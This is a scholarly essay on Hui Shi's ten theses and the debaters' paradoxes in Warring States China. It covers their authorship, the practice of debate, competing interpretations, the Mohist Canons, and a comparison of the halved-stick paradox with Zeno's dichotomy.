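# Hui Shi's ten theses and the twenty-one paradoxes of the debaters

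## The text, its author and the practice of debate

Hui Shi's ten theses and the twenty-one paradoxes of the debaters are two lists of short statements from ancient China, most of them puzzling and several apparently false. The first list includes "linked rings can be taken apart", and the second includes "an egg has feathers". Both lists survive complete only in "Under Heaven" (*Tianxia*), the last chapter of the Daoist anthology *Zhuangzi*, in which an unnamed author surveys the thinkers of the Warring States period (479–221 BCE). The author credits the ten theses to Hui Shi, a politician and thinker of the fourth century BCE, and the twenty-one paradoxes to the debaters (*bian zhe*), people who argued in public over how words apply to things. The author also says that the debaters went on answering Hui Shi with such sayings all their lives.

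Almost none of the statements comes with an argument, and the man who recorded them disapproved of Hui Shi. In Burton Watson's translation, *The Complete Works of Zhuangzi* (2013), the writer says that Hui Shi's writings "would fill five carriages" but calls his doctrines "jumbled and perverse". He compares Hui Shi's abilities, measured against Heaven and earth, to the labour of a gnat. He ends the chapter by lamenting that Hui Shi wasted his talents chasing the "ten thousand things", the usual Chinese phrase for everything there is. Every account of what the statements mean is therefore a reconstruction, and much depends on who reported them, when, and what kind of debate they came from.

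### Hui Shi and the debaters

Hui Shi lived from about 370 to 310 BCE. Early writers tell three kinds of story about him. Chris Fraser notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life of Hui Shi* that no single source connects them.

In the political stories, Hui Shi serves King Hui of Wei, a state also called Liang. *The Annals of Lü Buwei* (about 235 BCE) makes him chief minister and says the king honoured him with the title "Uncle". In it he also drafts a law code that everyone praises until a rival dismisses it as unworkable, and he is blamed for the decline of Wei. Other writers give him a lower rank. Xu (1997), in *The Unique Features of Hui Shi's Thought*, retells a dispute over an alliance for war, in which every other minister sided against Hui Shi, who wanted peace. Hui Shi told the king that opinion tends to divide about evenly even on small matters, so unanimity on such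 a grave question meant that half the court was hiding its view.

In the *Zhuangzi*, Hui Shi is the Daoist thinker Zhuangzi's friend and opponent in argument. In the best-known scene, the two men are on a bridge, and Zhuangzi remarks that the minnows below are happy. Hui Shi asks how he can know that, not being a fish. Zhuangzi retorts that Hui Shi, not being Zhuangzi, cannot know what Zhuangzi knows. Hui Shi accepts this but replies that, by the same reasoning, Zhuangzi cannot know about the fish. Zhuangzi answers with a pun. The word for "how" can also mean "from where", so he says that he knows it from the bridge. Fraser suspects that the friendship may be little more than a storyteller's device.

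Outside "Under Heaven", there is little evidence about Hui Shi as a debater, only some remarks by the Confucian Xunzi and two passing references elsewhere in the *Zhuangzi*. Fraser suggests that the five carts of books may have been Hui Shi's library rather than his own writings, since the Han dynasty's official bibliographers knew of only one scroll under his name, now lost.

The debaters were travelling political advisers. They flourished for about a century and a half, until the Qin unification of 221 BCE left them without rival courts to advise. Gongsun Long (about 320–250 BCE) won fame among them by arguing that a white horse is not a horse. Modern books usually place him and Hui Shi in the "School of Names" (*ming jia*), a label neither man would have known. Han dynasty scholars introduced it in the second century BCE when sorting earlier thought into schools, and bibliographers later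 listed seven men under it. These included the lawyer Deng Xi, who died in 501 BCE, and Yin Wen, who was best known for preaching that an insult is no disgrace.

Fraser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *School of Names*, calls the school a "taxonomical fiction" because its supposed members never formed a circle or shared a doctrine. Wang, in *New Investigations in the School of Names*, finds the school peculiar because, unlike the Confucians, Mohists, Daoists and Legalists, it had no distinctive political or ethical position. "Under Heaven" does not group people this way, and places Yin Wen beside the pacifist Song Xing, several pages away from Hui Shi.

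### How a debate worked

*Bian*, the word for debate, also means drawing distinctions. Two people dispute whether a thing is "this" (*shi*) or "not this" (*fei*), that is, whether a certain name fits it. They start from a model (*fa*, also the word for law) rather than a definition. One of them cites a standard or a clear case, and they compare the thing with it. If the thing has the relevant features, the name applies. The procedure drew heavily on litigation, where a speaker cites a precedent and argues that the present case is or is not like it.

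A story in the *Annals* about Yin Wen and King Min of Qi makes the moves easy to follow, though the compilers may have invented it. Yin Wen proposes that an "officer", a rank something like a knight, has four marks. He is filial to his parents, loyal to his ruler, trustworthy, and brotherly to his neighbours. The king agrees and says he would gladly appoint such a man. Yin Wen then supposes that somebody insults the man in public and the man does not fight. The king says he would no longer appoint him, because he is disgraced. Yin Wen replies that the man still has all four marks and asks whether he is an officer or not. The king has no answer, because he accepted one standard for the name and then judged by another.

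In the *Shuo Yuan*, a Han collection of anecdotes, Hui Shi defends arguing by comparison. Someone tells the king of Liang that Hui Shi would be unable to speak if he could not use analogies, so the next day the king asks him to speak without them. Hui Shi asks the king to imagine a man who does not know what a *dan* is. Telling the man that a *dan* is like a *dan* would not help, but telling him that it is like a bow with a bamboo string would. The king accepts Hui Shi's argument that a ban on analogies makes no sense, because to explain something is to use what a person knows to convey what he does not know.

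The reply is itself an analogy, in which Hui Shi names a familiar thing and then says how the new one differs. Fraser remarks in his *Notes to School of Names*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it contains no definition in the Greek manner. A. C. Graham, whose edition of the Mohist logical writings is still standard, took the story as a hint that Hui Shi shared the Mohists' view of language, in which speakers use a name to tell hearers that an object is like others they already know.

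If names are based on likeness, the speaker's choice of likeness matters a great deal. Xu quotes another saying of Hui Shi's, preserved in the *Han Feizi*, about a madman who runs east with a pursuer running east behind him. Both run east, but for different reasons, so they can correctly be described as alike or as different, and a debater could argue from either description.

### The ten theses

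"Under Heaven" introduces the theses with a phrase, *li wu zhi yi*, that scholars interpret differently. Fraser translates it as "intending to tabulate things". The reformer and scholar Liang Qichao, whom Xu follows, thought it meant analysing the general principles of mathematics and physics. The Chinese below comes from the Chinese Text Project's *Tian Xia*, with the punctuation lightly adjusted. The numbering and the count of ten are modern. James Legge, whose Victorian translation accompanies the Chinese there, splits each of theses 3 and 4 in two, which gives twelve sayings.

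1. 至大無外,謂之大一;至小無內,謂之小一。 The greatest thing has nothing outside it: call it the Great One. The smallest thing has nothing inside it: call it the Small One.
2. 無厚不可積也,其大千里。 The dimensionless cannot pile up, yet it is a thousand *li* in size.
3. 天與地卑,山與澤平。 The sky is as low as the earth; mountains and marshes are level.
4. 日方中方睨,物方生方死。 The moment the sun is at noon, it is sinking. The moment a thing is alive, it is dying.
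5. 大同而與小同異,此之謂小同異;萬物畢同畢異,此之謂大同異。 Being the same on a large scale differs from being the same on a small scale: call this small sameness and difference. The ten thousand things are all the same and all different: call this great sameness and difference.
6. 南方無窮而有窮。 The south has no limit and has a limit.
7. 今日適越而昔來。 I set out for Yue today and arrived yesterday.
8. 連環可解也。 Linked rings can be taken apart.
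9. 我知天下之中央,燕之北,越之南是也。 I know where the middle of the world is: north of Yan and south of Yue.
10. 氾愛萬物,天地一體也。 Care for all the ten thousand things; heaven and earth are one body.

"Dimensionless" in thesis 2 translates *wu hou*, literally "without thickness". A *li* was roughly 400 metres. Thesis 9 puts the middle of the world north of Yan, the northernmost of the Warring States, and also south of Yue, the southernmost. Theses 1, 5 and 10 read as plain doctrine, while the other seven are paradoxes.

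### Who wrote them

For centuries most editors believed that Zhuangzi himself had written "Under Heaven" as a postscript to his book. *关于《庄子·天下》篇成文年代及作者身份、立场问题* (2025), an article on the chapter's date and authorship, traces this belief to the influence of two Song dynasty writers, Wang Anshi and Su Shi. The Ming scholar Zhu Dezhi rejected the attribution, and in modern times more scholars have come to share his view. The article argues that a later follower of Zhuangzi wrote the chapter near the end of the Warring States period.

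Brooks (2017), in *Jwangdz 33*, argues for a date about a century later, around 137 BCE. No source from before the Han dynasty mentions the chapter. Its plan also resembles that of an essay on six schools that the court astrologer Sima Tan wrote at about that time; both review several rival positions and favour Daoism. Brooks adds that "Under Heaven" describes quarrelling Mohist sects much as *Han Feizi* chapter 50 does. This last argument is weaker than the others because it depends on Brooks's Han date for the *Han Feizi* chapter. On the more usual date, in the third century BCE, the resemblance would suggest an earlier date for "Under Heaven". Fraser also prefers the middle of the second century BCE. The early date places the chapter two or three generations after Hui Shi's death, and the late date places it more than a century and a half after.

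Jiang Limei (蒋丽梅, 2026), in *地理与思想* ("Geography and Thought"), finds that the chapter's author had a Daoist bias, a perspective centred on the state of Song, and a tendency to portray thinkers in a way that favours the root of a teaching over its dealings with particular things. A writer with those tastes would have had little patience for a man who tried to explain everything, as Hui Shi did if one anecdote in the chapter is true. When a stranger asked him why the sky does not fall and what causes wind, rain and thunder, he reportedly answered at once and would not stop.

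The earlier witness is Xunzi, writing in the third century BCE, and he was just as hostile. He assigns seven sayings jointly to Hui Shi and Deng Xi:

- Mountains and abysses are level.
- Heaven and earth are side by side.
- Qi and Qin are adjacent (Qi lay on the east coast, Qin in the far west).
- It enters by the ear.
- It leaves by the mouth.
- Hooks have whiskers (some editors emend this to "old women have beards").
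- Eggs have feathers.

Deng Xi lived about two hundred years before Hui Shi, so Xunzi can hardly be recording a joint doctrine. More likely, he used the two men to represent a style of argument he disliked. If so, the list is weak evidence for what either man said.

It also overlaps very little with the ten theses. The first two sayings together correspond to thesis 3, and the one about Qi and Qin loosely resembles thesis 9. The feathered eggs appear in "Under Heaven", but among the twenty-one paradoxes, which are attributed to Hui Shi's opponents. A version of thesis 7 appears in chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the chapter's author mentions Hui Shi but does not connect him with the paradoxes there. Sayings of this kind seem to have circulated without being credited to any one person. Thesis 3 is the only one that an earlier writer links to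 Hui Shi by name, and anonymous followers who took him as their figurehead may have composed some or all of the rest. Fraser dates the theses to the late fourth or the third century BCE. "Hui Shi" is a convenient name for the author or authors, and the philosophical interest of the theses does not depend on who wrote them.

Xunzi and the Legalist Han Feizi, both hostile witnesses, had little reason to preserve the arguments. Xunzi complained that Hui Shi ignored ritual and right conduct, and that his ideas, however clever, were of no use in government. Han Feizi likewise found such talk exquisite but without application. Xu observes that hardly any of these critics asked whether the statements were true. Critics who thought the statements useless could quote them without reporting the arguments for them, which they would have needed to do to refute them.

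### A test for readings

Because the arguments are lost, an ingenious reader can make almost any theory fit a five-character sentence such as thesis 8. The safeguard is to accept only readings that rest on ideas someone in early China is known to have held. Fraser applies this test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It rules out, for example, an influential interpretation of Gongsun Long's white horse in which he distinguished two universals, horseness and white-horseness. Most Western scholars have dropped that interpretation because no ancient Chinese philosopher believed in universals as real things.

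The main source for checking interpretations is the Mohist Canons, a set of very short definitions and arguments on language, knowledge, geometry and optics. Later followers of Mozi, the founder of the Mohist movement, wrote them at roughly the time of Gongsun Long. Scholars cite them by Graham's numbers. Canon A71, for instance, covers the comparison with a model that is central to debate, in which something is "so" when its features are like those of the model.

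The Canons suit the purpose because the Mohists argued about the same things. "Under Heaven" reports that rival Mohist sects recited their canon and attacked one another over "the same and different" and "hard and white", and other early writers use both phrases as shorthand for the debaters. "Hard and white" would be nearly meaningless without the Canons, where it is a technical term for two features that fill the same space throughout, like the hardness and whiteness of a white stone. "Dimensionless" is another such term. The Mohists used it in their geometry, so Fraser (2020), in *Paradoxes in the School of Names*, takes it to refer to a geometric point.

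The Mohists were also Hui Shi's rivals, and a number of the Canons look like rebuttals of the debaters. The Mohists held that nature itself sorts things into kinds, and thesis 5 gives some reason to doubt that Hui Shi agreed. The Canons can therefore show what a word meant and which problems people were discussing, but not which side Hui Shi took.

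## Sameness, difference and point of view in the ten theses

In thesis 5, Hui Shi distinguishes two levels of sameness and difference. On the small, everyday level, things that share much differ from things that share little. On the great level, the ten thousand things are all the same and all different. This thesis is hard to reconcile with the Mohists' belief in natural kinds.

A white horse and a black horse are the same in kind and different in colour, which is small sameness and difference. Someone who sorts more finely will notice that two white horses differ in height or markings, and eventually that no two horses are quite alike. Coarser sorting groups horses with oxen as animals, animals with trees as living things, and trees with stones as things. The scholar Hu Shih illustrated the fine differences with coins, since no two from the same mould are exactly alike. Tian Baoxiang (田宝祥,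 2025) quotes this example in *《墨经》与惠施"历物十事"* ("The Mohist Canons and Hui Shi's Ten Theses").

Few people would deny either extreme, but there is dispute over whether any level in between is the right one. The Mohists listed four ways of being the same: two names can belong to one thing, and two things can be parts of one whole, be together in one place, or share a feature and so belong to one kind. But they never settled which shared features make a kind. The philosopher Chad Hansen notes that they could count oxen and horses as one kind, and that their clear examples of things too unlike to compare were extreme, such as "Which is longer, wood or night?" They condemned "wild" groupings without giving a way to identify them. An opponent could therefore accept their account of kinds and still draw the lines almost anywhere.

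Fraser suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that thesis 5 is probably the basis of several of the paradoxes. Theses 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 each cancel an ordinary distinction of place or time, which is easy for a speaker who is free to choose the level of comparison. A speaker can also do this with indexicals, which are words such as "south", "today" and "here" that refer to different things depending on who speaks, where and when. Hansen thinks indexicals are the key to theses 6, 7 and 9.

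### Mountains, marshes and the centre of the world

Thesis 3, that the sky is as low as the earth and mountains are level with marshes, makes most sense beside thesis 1, where Hui Shi defines the Great One as what has nothing outside it. Christoph Harbsmeier (1998), in *Language and Logic*, shows how unusual that definition was by comparing it with an early story. Duke Jing asks the statesman Yanzi whether there is an infinitely large thing, and Yanzi tells him about a bird, the Peng, whose tail fills the space between heaven and earth. One can always imagine a bigger bird, but nothing can be bigger than the Great One because nothing is outside it. The heights of the sky and the mountains are both negligible compared with an endless universe.

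This reading has better support than most because its standard of comparison comes from the same list of theses. It also fits Hui Shi's wording. Yiu-ming Fung (2014), reviewing Bernard Solomon's *On the School of Names in Ancient China*, endorses Li Cunshan's observation that comparison with the infinite can make the sky *as low as* the earth but never lower, and Hui Shi claims only that it is as low. Chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi*, by contrast, says that Mount Tai is small and that nothing in the world is bigger than the tip of an autumn hair, a reversal that no common measure would produce. The reading does assume that the universe is infinite, which thesis 1 does not establish. A finite universe could also have nothing outside it, and a mountain's height would then be a very small part of the whole but not nothing.

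The same idea may explain thesis 9, on the middle of the world. On a large enough scale, the distance between Yan in the north and Yue in the south vanishes, and one spot can lie beyond both. Sima Biao, a commentator of the third century CE, instead took the point to be that space has no limits, and Graham agreed. If space extends forever in every direction, no place is nearer the edge than any other, so any place can count as the centre, even one beyond the frontier. Sima Biao wrote more than five hundred years after Hui Shi, so his comment is evidence of how an educated reader understood the thesis, not of what Hui Shi argued.

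An indexical reading of thesis 9 is less convincing. People north of Yan and people south of Yue may well each call their own country the centre, but the thesis begins "I know where the middle of the world is", and the speaker is presumably not standing in either of the places it names. If space is infinite, the claim is true whoever makes it. There is little in the text to decide between the readings based on scale and on infinite space. Scale better explains how a single spot can have two incompatible locations, while infinite space better explains why that spot is called the middle.

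### The limitless south

Thesis 6, that the south has no limit and has a limit, looks like a contradiction, especially by the Mohists' definition. They define a region as limited if at some point ahead there is no room for another measuring length, and as limitless if there is always room. No region can be both limited and limitless in this sense, so a defender of the thesis has to change the meaning of a word or the point of view.

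Solomon takes "south" in two senses, as a direction that goes on for ever and as a region that comes to an end. Fung objects that this turns the thesis into a plain truth built on an ambiguous word, with no philosophical difficulty left. Hansen's approach suggests an indexical reading instead, in which south is always south of somebody and so has a limit at the speaker's feet. But the Mohist definition concerns what lies ahead of the traveller, and the speaker's feet are where the traveller starts. Fraser mentions a further possibility, that south must stop somewhere to be distinct from the other three directions, but considers both this and the indexical reading too speculative to be justified.

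Harbsmeier reconstructs an argument that the limitless south also has a limit. If the south is limitless, there is no second limitless thing outside it, so it excludes something and to that extent has a limit. He finds the thought in the Daoist book *Liezi*, where a sage tells King Tang that "outside the limitless there is no further limitless". Harbsmeier thinks that this part of the *Liezi* may quote a lost chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, and Graham suggested to him that it may echo Hui Shi's own reasoning. The link to Hui Shi therefore rests on one conjecture built on another. The sage also draws the opposite conclusion, saying that he knows on this basis that things are limitless and that he does not know of any limit.

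The Mohist Canons offer firmer ground. Canon B73, which Fraser (2024), in *Supplement to Mohist Canons*, translates and explains, deals with an objection to the Mohist teaching that one should care for everybody. The objector argues that nobody knows whether the south has a limit, or whether people fill it. Nobody therefore knows whether one could ever come to the end of all the people there are, and it is perverse to insist on caring for every one of them. The Mohists answer with a dilemma:

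- If people do not fill the limitless, then their number has a limit, and there is no difficulty in including them all.
- If people do fill the limitless, then something has gone all the way through it, so the limitless can be exhausted, and the people in it can be too.

The first half of the reply fails by modern standards. If one person lived at every second milestone along an endless road, people would not fill the road, yet there would be infinitely many of them. The second half is more relevant here because it concludes that the limitless can be exhausted, which is very nearly thesis 6. B73 shows that "the south" was a stock example of the limitless and that people argued about it in connection with universal care, the subject of thesis 10. Hui Shi might have held that even a limitless south has a limit in order to show that care can reach everyone. Neither text confirms this guess,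 but it at least starts from an argument that somebody in early China is known to have made.

### Noon, death and the road to Yue

In thesis 4, the sun begins to sink at the moment it reaches noon, and a thing is dying at the moment it is alive. On the simplest reading, Hui Shi describes one process from two points of view. For example, a growing child is also getting closer to death. Xu adds that the thesis shows neither description is the only correct one, and that it need not abolish the difference between living and dying.

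Harbsmeier reads the thesis more exactly, as a puzzle about instants. If noon takes no time, the sun never stays at its height. The instant of noon is both the end of the sun's climb and the start of its descent, so it belongs to both. The Mohists defined noon as when the sun is due south, but a moving sun is exactly due south only for an instant, so their definition does not avoid the puzzle. The historian of philosophy Pang Pu, whom Tian quotes, reaches a similar result by denying that there is any such instant. In his view, Hui Shi thought of time as a flow with no boundary between noon and afternoon.

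An early writer uses the idea in chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi*, saying that things are alive and dying at once and then treating what one may and may not assert in the same way. *The Unifying Vision* quotes Graham's comment that the writer is attacking debate itself, because at any moment of change both alternatives are admissible and so neither side can win. The passage is good evidence that the thesis, or something close to it, circulated as a point about change and judgement, but we cannot tell from it whether Hui Shi had instants in mind.

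Thesis 7, "I set out for Yue today and arrived yesterday", is harder. Graham and Harbsmeier treat it the same way. Suppose a traveller crosses the border into Yue at the exact instant when one day becomes the next. That instant belongs to both days, so he goes to Yue today if it is counted with the new day, and he arrived yesterday if it is counted with the old one. This solution works only if "going to Yue" means stepping over the border, with no journey beforehand.

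There are two simpler proposals. One is that *xi*, the word for "yesterday", can also mean "the past", and a traveller has always already arrived by the time he can report it. The other follows Hansen in focusing on the word "today". A man who sets out today and reaches Yue the next morning will then call the day he left "yesterday". This explains why the names of the days change, but it places the departure in yesterday, whereas the paradox places the arrival there. Chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi* doesn't support any of these solutions, since it uses the saying as a byword for the impossible. Of the five paradoxes, this one has the weakest explanations.

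### From many distinctions to one body

Thesis 10 has a different tone: "Care for all the ten thousand things; heaven and earth are one body." Hu Shih proposed in 1922 that the other nine lead up to it, and many interpreters have followed him. Fraser tentatively does so too, for three reasons. It comes last. It is the only thesis with ethical content. And Hui Shi states it without qualification, where the pattern of thesis 5 would lead one to expect that heaven and earth are one body in one respect and many in another. Fraser reconstructs the argument in four steps:

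1. People can redraw the relations of sameness and difference in indefinitely many ways, each justified by some standard.
2. So nature does not fix any single way of drawing them.
3. So the world in itself contains no distinctions; human conventions establish them.
4. So in itself the world is one whole, and since we are parts of it we should care for everything in it.

Hu Shih and Graham compared this with the monism of the Greek philosopher Parmenides, but the resemblance is slight. Parmenides argued that what is real cannot change or be divided, which makes the world of the senses in some way unreal. On Fraser's reconstruction, Hui Shi accepts that horses really differ from oxen and denies only that this difference matters more than countless others.

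Step 2 already goes beyond step 1. Fraser illustrates the monist idea with the human body, which we can divide into arms, legs and torso or treat as a single thing. But he also points out that some divisions seem more natural than others. A finger is intuitively a distinct part of a body, a random cube of flesh from the calf is less so, and the left ring finger, right eye and spleen together hardly seem to be a part at all. Perhaps something other than convention makes the finger a better candidate. The Mohists would certainly have said so, although, as Hansen observes, their theory of kinds did not show how.

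The move to step 4 has attracted more criticism. Hansen accuses Hui Shi of a "verification fallacy". On his reading, Hui Shi argues that no distinctions are real because we cannot know which ones are, and so tacitly assumes that a distinction exists only if we can know that it does. Fraser agrees that the conclusion does not follow but thinks this is the wrong diagnosis, because nothing in the ten theses is about what we can know. He thinks the argument has a simpler fault, which is that it is inconsistent. If no scheme of distinctions is privileged, then neither is the scheme of drawing none, yet Hui Shi treats this one way of describing the world as the way the world is.

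Fraser's diagnosis fits the text better. Feng Qi, another historian whom Tian quotes, identifies a mistake that could have led Hui Shi into the inconsistency. All things are the same in kind, because each is a thing, but it does not follow that they are parts of one body, any more than all the world's horses make up one horse. The Mohists distinguished these two relations in their list of four, and on Feng's account Hui Shi confused them.

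Fung interprets "one body" in thesis 10 by distinguishing "all in one", a whole with many parts, from "all is one", a mystical unity without parts. He attributes the first view to Hui Shi and the second to Zhuangzi. The thesis's word for "body", *ti*, supports his reading, since it is also the Mohists' technical term for a part of a whole. On this reading, Hui Shi would escape two early objections to denying all distinctions, because a whole with parts still contains distinctions. The first, from the Mohists, is that anyone who rejects calling things "not this" is thereby calling something "not this". The second, in the *Zhuangzi*, is that the one, together with the statement that it is one, already makes two.

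On Fung's reading, however, thesis 10 hardly needs the four-step argument. Thesis 1 is enough, because if the Great One has nothing outside it, everything is inside it. Fung separately doubts whether "everything" forms a whole, since the mathematician Georg Cantor held that the totality of everything thinkable cannot exist together as one finished thing. That is a problem for a totality of all thoughts and sets, but less obviously for heaven and earth.

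The idea of a whole with parts does not supply a reason to care about the parts. Fraser takes the intended inference to be that if everything is one unit, my care for myself should extend to the rest of it. This goes further than the Mohists, who asked for care for all people, not for all things. But people do not care equally about every part of even their own bodies, and they cut their nails without regret. Being part of the same whole may be a reason for some concern, but not for equal concern.

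The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions that the inconsistency can be avoided by reading thesis 10 as ethical advice. Hui Shi would then be recommending that we look at the world as one body, without claiming that this view is truer than others. Fung describes Hui Shi's purpose similarly, saying that seeing every viewpoint as partial should move people from excluding others to including them. This reading makes thesis 10 consistent with thesis 5, but it fits the wording less well, since "heaven and earth are one body" has the form of a statement of fact. It also gives up one of Fraser's three reasons for the monist reading, the unqualified form of the thesis. The ethical reading still seems preferable, because otherwise thesis 10 would conflict with thesis 5.

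### Readings that start elsewhere

Some scholars deny that unity was the point. Xu argues that Hui Shi cared most about diversity and wanted rival opinions to survive side by side. Yang Junguang, whose view Tian reports, takes "care for all the ten thousand things" to mean a wide interest in studying them, because each is different and irreplaceable. This reading fits the account of Hui Shi explaining thunder to a stranger without pausing to think. However, it does not explain why the thesis goes on to say that things form one body, since that does not strengthen a reason based on their differences.

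Graham kept the monist conclusion but reached it differently. He thought one could read the whole list as proof that nobody can divide space and time without contradiction, and summed up the lesson as "Since division leads to contradiction don't divide at all". This reading fits instants and borders well but fits thesis 5 badly, since Hui Shi gives "all the same and all different" a name there and shows no sign of wanting to avoid it. Fraser makes the same objection more generally, arguing that Hui Shi welcomes contradictions and explains them by a change of standard.

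*A Russellian Interpretation for Hui Shi's "Ten Theses"* (2019) starts from a tension in the monist reading, on which the theses are intelligible only if there are many points of view, yet conclude that everything is one. To resolve it, the article adapts Bertrand Russell's construction of instants of time out of events. In the second half of thesis 4, a thing's being alive overlaps with its dying, and the article takes this overlap to define an exact instant. Ordering events then produces a single timeline, so many perspectives generate one whole. The article connects this with *fang*, the adverb in thesis 4 that means "just then", and with its later history as a marker of tense and aspect. The construction shows how plurality and unity could fit together. As history, however, it relies heavily on one adverb, and a single timeline falls short of showing that heaven and earth are one body.

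In a 1985 study, Jean-Paul Reding doubted that the theses were scientific paradoxes and related them to the social and political conditions of the time. Harbsmeier allows for such a reading of thesis 3. He cites a passage in the *Guanzi*, a collection of early political writings, where the writer asks how a small rise could make a flat plain high. The attached commentary applies the image to character, explaining that minor good points do not make up for a major failing such as cruelty in a parent. High and low ground could therefore stand for worthy and unworthy people. But the writer of the passage wants to keep the two apart, while Hui Shi levels them, so the passage shows at most that such a metaphor was available.

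Scholars have usually interpreted Hui Shi through his arguments with Zhuangzi, but Tian thinks the Mohist Canons were the more direct source. The Canons define "level" as being of the same height, and Hui Shi says that mountains and marshes are level. They define noon as the time when the sun is due south, while he says the noon sun is already sinking. They also discuss whether one can exhaust the south, which he says both has a limit and has none. The Mohists explain how to count several things as one body. For example, an ox and a horse are two, but "ox-horse" is one, and five fingers make one hand. Tian remarks that the Mohists reason from parts to whole and back, while Hui Shi goes only from the many to the one.

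These parallels establish a shared vocabulary, but they are weaker evidence of who was answering whom. Tian dates the Canons no later than the middle of the Warring States period, partly on the principle that positive statements come before the paradoxes that contradict them. But a definition of "level" might equally be a response to the claim that mountains and marshes are level, and the more common dating places the Canons in the time of Gongsun Long, a generation or two after Hui Shi. If later followers composed the theses in Hui Shi's name, Tian could be right that the Canons came before the theses but wrong that Hui Shi was responding to them.

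## The halved stick, points without size and Zeno

Hui Shi's Small One, his thesis about the dimensionless and his thesis about linked rings all seem to concern what is left when someone divides a thing as far as it will go. The easiest way into them is a saying of his opponents, the last of the twenty-one paradoxes:

一尺之捶，日取其半，萬世不竭。 Take half of a one-foot stick every day, and in ten thousand ages it will not run out.

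The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miscellaneous Paradoxes* treats this paradox as self-explanatory, though most of the others on the list are not. The cutter removes half of what is left each day, so half a foot remains after the first day, a quarter after the second and an eighth after the third. After *n* days, (1/2)ⁿ of a foot remains and the cutter has removed 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. The remainder is never zero, however large *n* is, so the cutting never ends.

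The saying is false of an actual wooden stick. Boltz and Schemmel (2016), in *Theoretical Reflections on Elementary Actions and Instrumental Practices*, give the Chinese foot of the time as 23 to 24 cm. If the stick starts at 23 cm, the piece left after ten days is about a fifth of a millimetre long, and around day 31 it is the size of an atom. The debaters must have known that no knife could keep halving the stick past the second week, so they were presumably talking about length. The saying is true of length if every length has a half, which anyone who believed in a smallest possible length would deny.

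### The stick and the runner

The saying resembles an argument by Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher born around 490 BCE, more than a century before Hui Shi. His argument is known as the dichotomy, or "cutting in two", and survives through Aristotle. It has five steps:

1. To reach the end of a course, a runner must first cover half of it.
2. She must then cover half of what remains, then half of what still remains, and so on without end.
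3. Her run therefore consists of infinitely many stages, each with some length.
4. Nobody can get through infinitely many stages in a finite time.
5. So she never reaches the end. The same is true of any distance, so nothing moves.

The debaters' stick matches the first three steps, with cuts in place of stages. Step 4 is also true of the stick, because each cut takes a whole day and infinitely many cuts would take infinitely many days. The conclusion that the stick never runs out is therefore correct and not absurd.

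The runner's stages, however, get shorter in time as well as in length. If she covers the course at a steady speed in one minute, they take 30 seconds, 15 seconds, 7.5 seconds and so on. After *n* stages she has been running for 60 × (1 − (1/2)ⁿ) seconds, which is always less than a minute. In the debaters' saying, the cutter makes only one cut every day. The stick would raise Zeno's problem only if he sped up in the same way as the runner's stages, making the first cut in half a day, the second in a quarter of a day and so on. He would then have made every cut by the end of one day, and at most a point could be left.

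Aristotle's first answer to Zeno was that time divides just as distance does, so each stage has exactly the time it needs. He realised that this was not enough, because the time then also has infinitely many parts, and Zeno could ask how those ever come to an end. In his fuller answer, he distinguished a line that one could go on dividing from a line that someone has actually divided. A continuous run has infinitely many halves only potentially. To make them actual, the runner would have to stop at the end of each one, and Aristotle agreed that nobody could complete an infinite series of separate runs.

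The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes* describes several problems with Aristotle's distinction between potential and actual infinity. Nobody has made the distinction fully clear. It also doesn't explain why the halves have a finite total, since one could potentially go on adding 1 + 1 + 1 for ever too. And a runner who rests between stages, for shorter and shorter times, can arguably finish infinitely many separate runs. The stick is a better example of Aristotle's potential infinity than the run is, because on any given day the cutter has made only finitely many cuts and can always make another.

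The modern answer uses limits. In the nineteenth century, Augustin-Louis Cauchy defined an infinite sum as the number that the running totals approach as closely as one likes. By this definition 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1, and the runner finishes in one minute. Intuition can mislead without this definition. The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … seems to add up to 0 if one pairs the terms from the start, and to 1 if one sets the first term aside and pairs the rest, but by Cauchy's definition it has no sum.

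The mathematics of limits shows how long the run takes, but not whether anyone could perform infinitely many distinct acts or whether real space and time are endlessly divisible. It also supports the debaters' claim, since the length of the stick has a limit of zero but is not zero on any day.

### Canon B60

The Mohists discussed halving in Canon B60. In Schemmel and Boltz's translation (*Theoretical Knowledge in the Mohist Canon*, 2022), someone who hoes only by halves makes no headway because of the *duan*, a tip or starting point. The Mohists add that once the worker has gone half-way, the mid-point becomes a new starting point and is no longer the middle of what lies ahead. The passage ends with "cannot be hoed", or "cannot be cut" if the verb means "chop".

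The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this as a solution to the stick paradox. Someone who insists on proceeding by halves will never reach the end, but nobody has to, and one can cover a measured length in a single stage. The Mohists do not draw this conclusion, but their wording suggests it because they blame the lack of headway on the method. It would be too weak as a reply to Zeno, who could grant that the run also divides harmlessly into two halves and still ask what is wrong with dividing it into infinitely many parts. Nor does it refute the debaters, who stipulated that the cutter takes half each day. It works only against someone who used the stick to argue that nobody can get to the end of anything.

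Tian interprets B60 in the opposite way, as a claim that repeatedly halving an object eventually leaves a *duan* that cannot be divided further. The closing words "cannot be cut" are the best evidence for this reading. But half of any length is still a length, so repeated halving never arrives at something indivisible unless there is a smallest length, and the Mohists do not say that there is. Their explanation also describes the *duan* as the place where the next stretch of work begins, whereas Tian takes it to be the last remaining piece of the object.

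Schemmel and Boltz think the Mohists were stating the paradox, with no solution in mind. They take the Mohists' point to be that a remaining half is logically inevitable. The Mohists' own example of such inevitability is that an elder brother must have a younger one, and a first half implies a second in the same way. This reading stays closest to the wording and doesn't require an unstated conclusion or smallest length.

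### A point or an atom?

Tian also thinks the *duan* was the source of Hui Shi's Small One, the smallest thing, which has nothing inside it. He cites the modern scholar Zhang Shizhao, who compared the *duan* with atoms and molecules. If that were right, Hui Shi might have believed in atoms, very small bodies with some size but no parts.

Little supports this. The Mohists define the *duan* as the foremost part of a thing, and they mean something like the tip of a measuring rod. Schemmel and Boltz find no theory in the Canons that the world consists of indivisible building blocks, nor any argument against one. Indian Buddhist scholars brought atomism to China from the second century CE, some four hundred years after the debaters. Chinese natural philosophers seem not to have adopted it even then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Atomism*.

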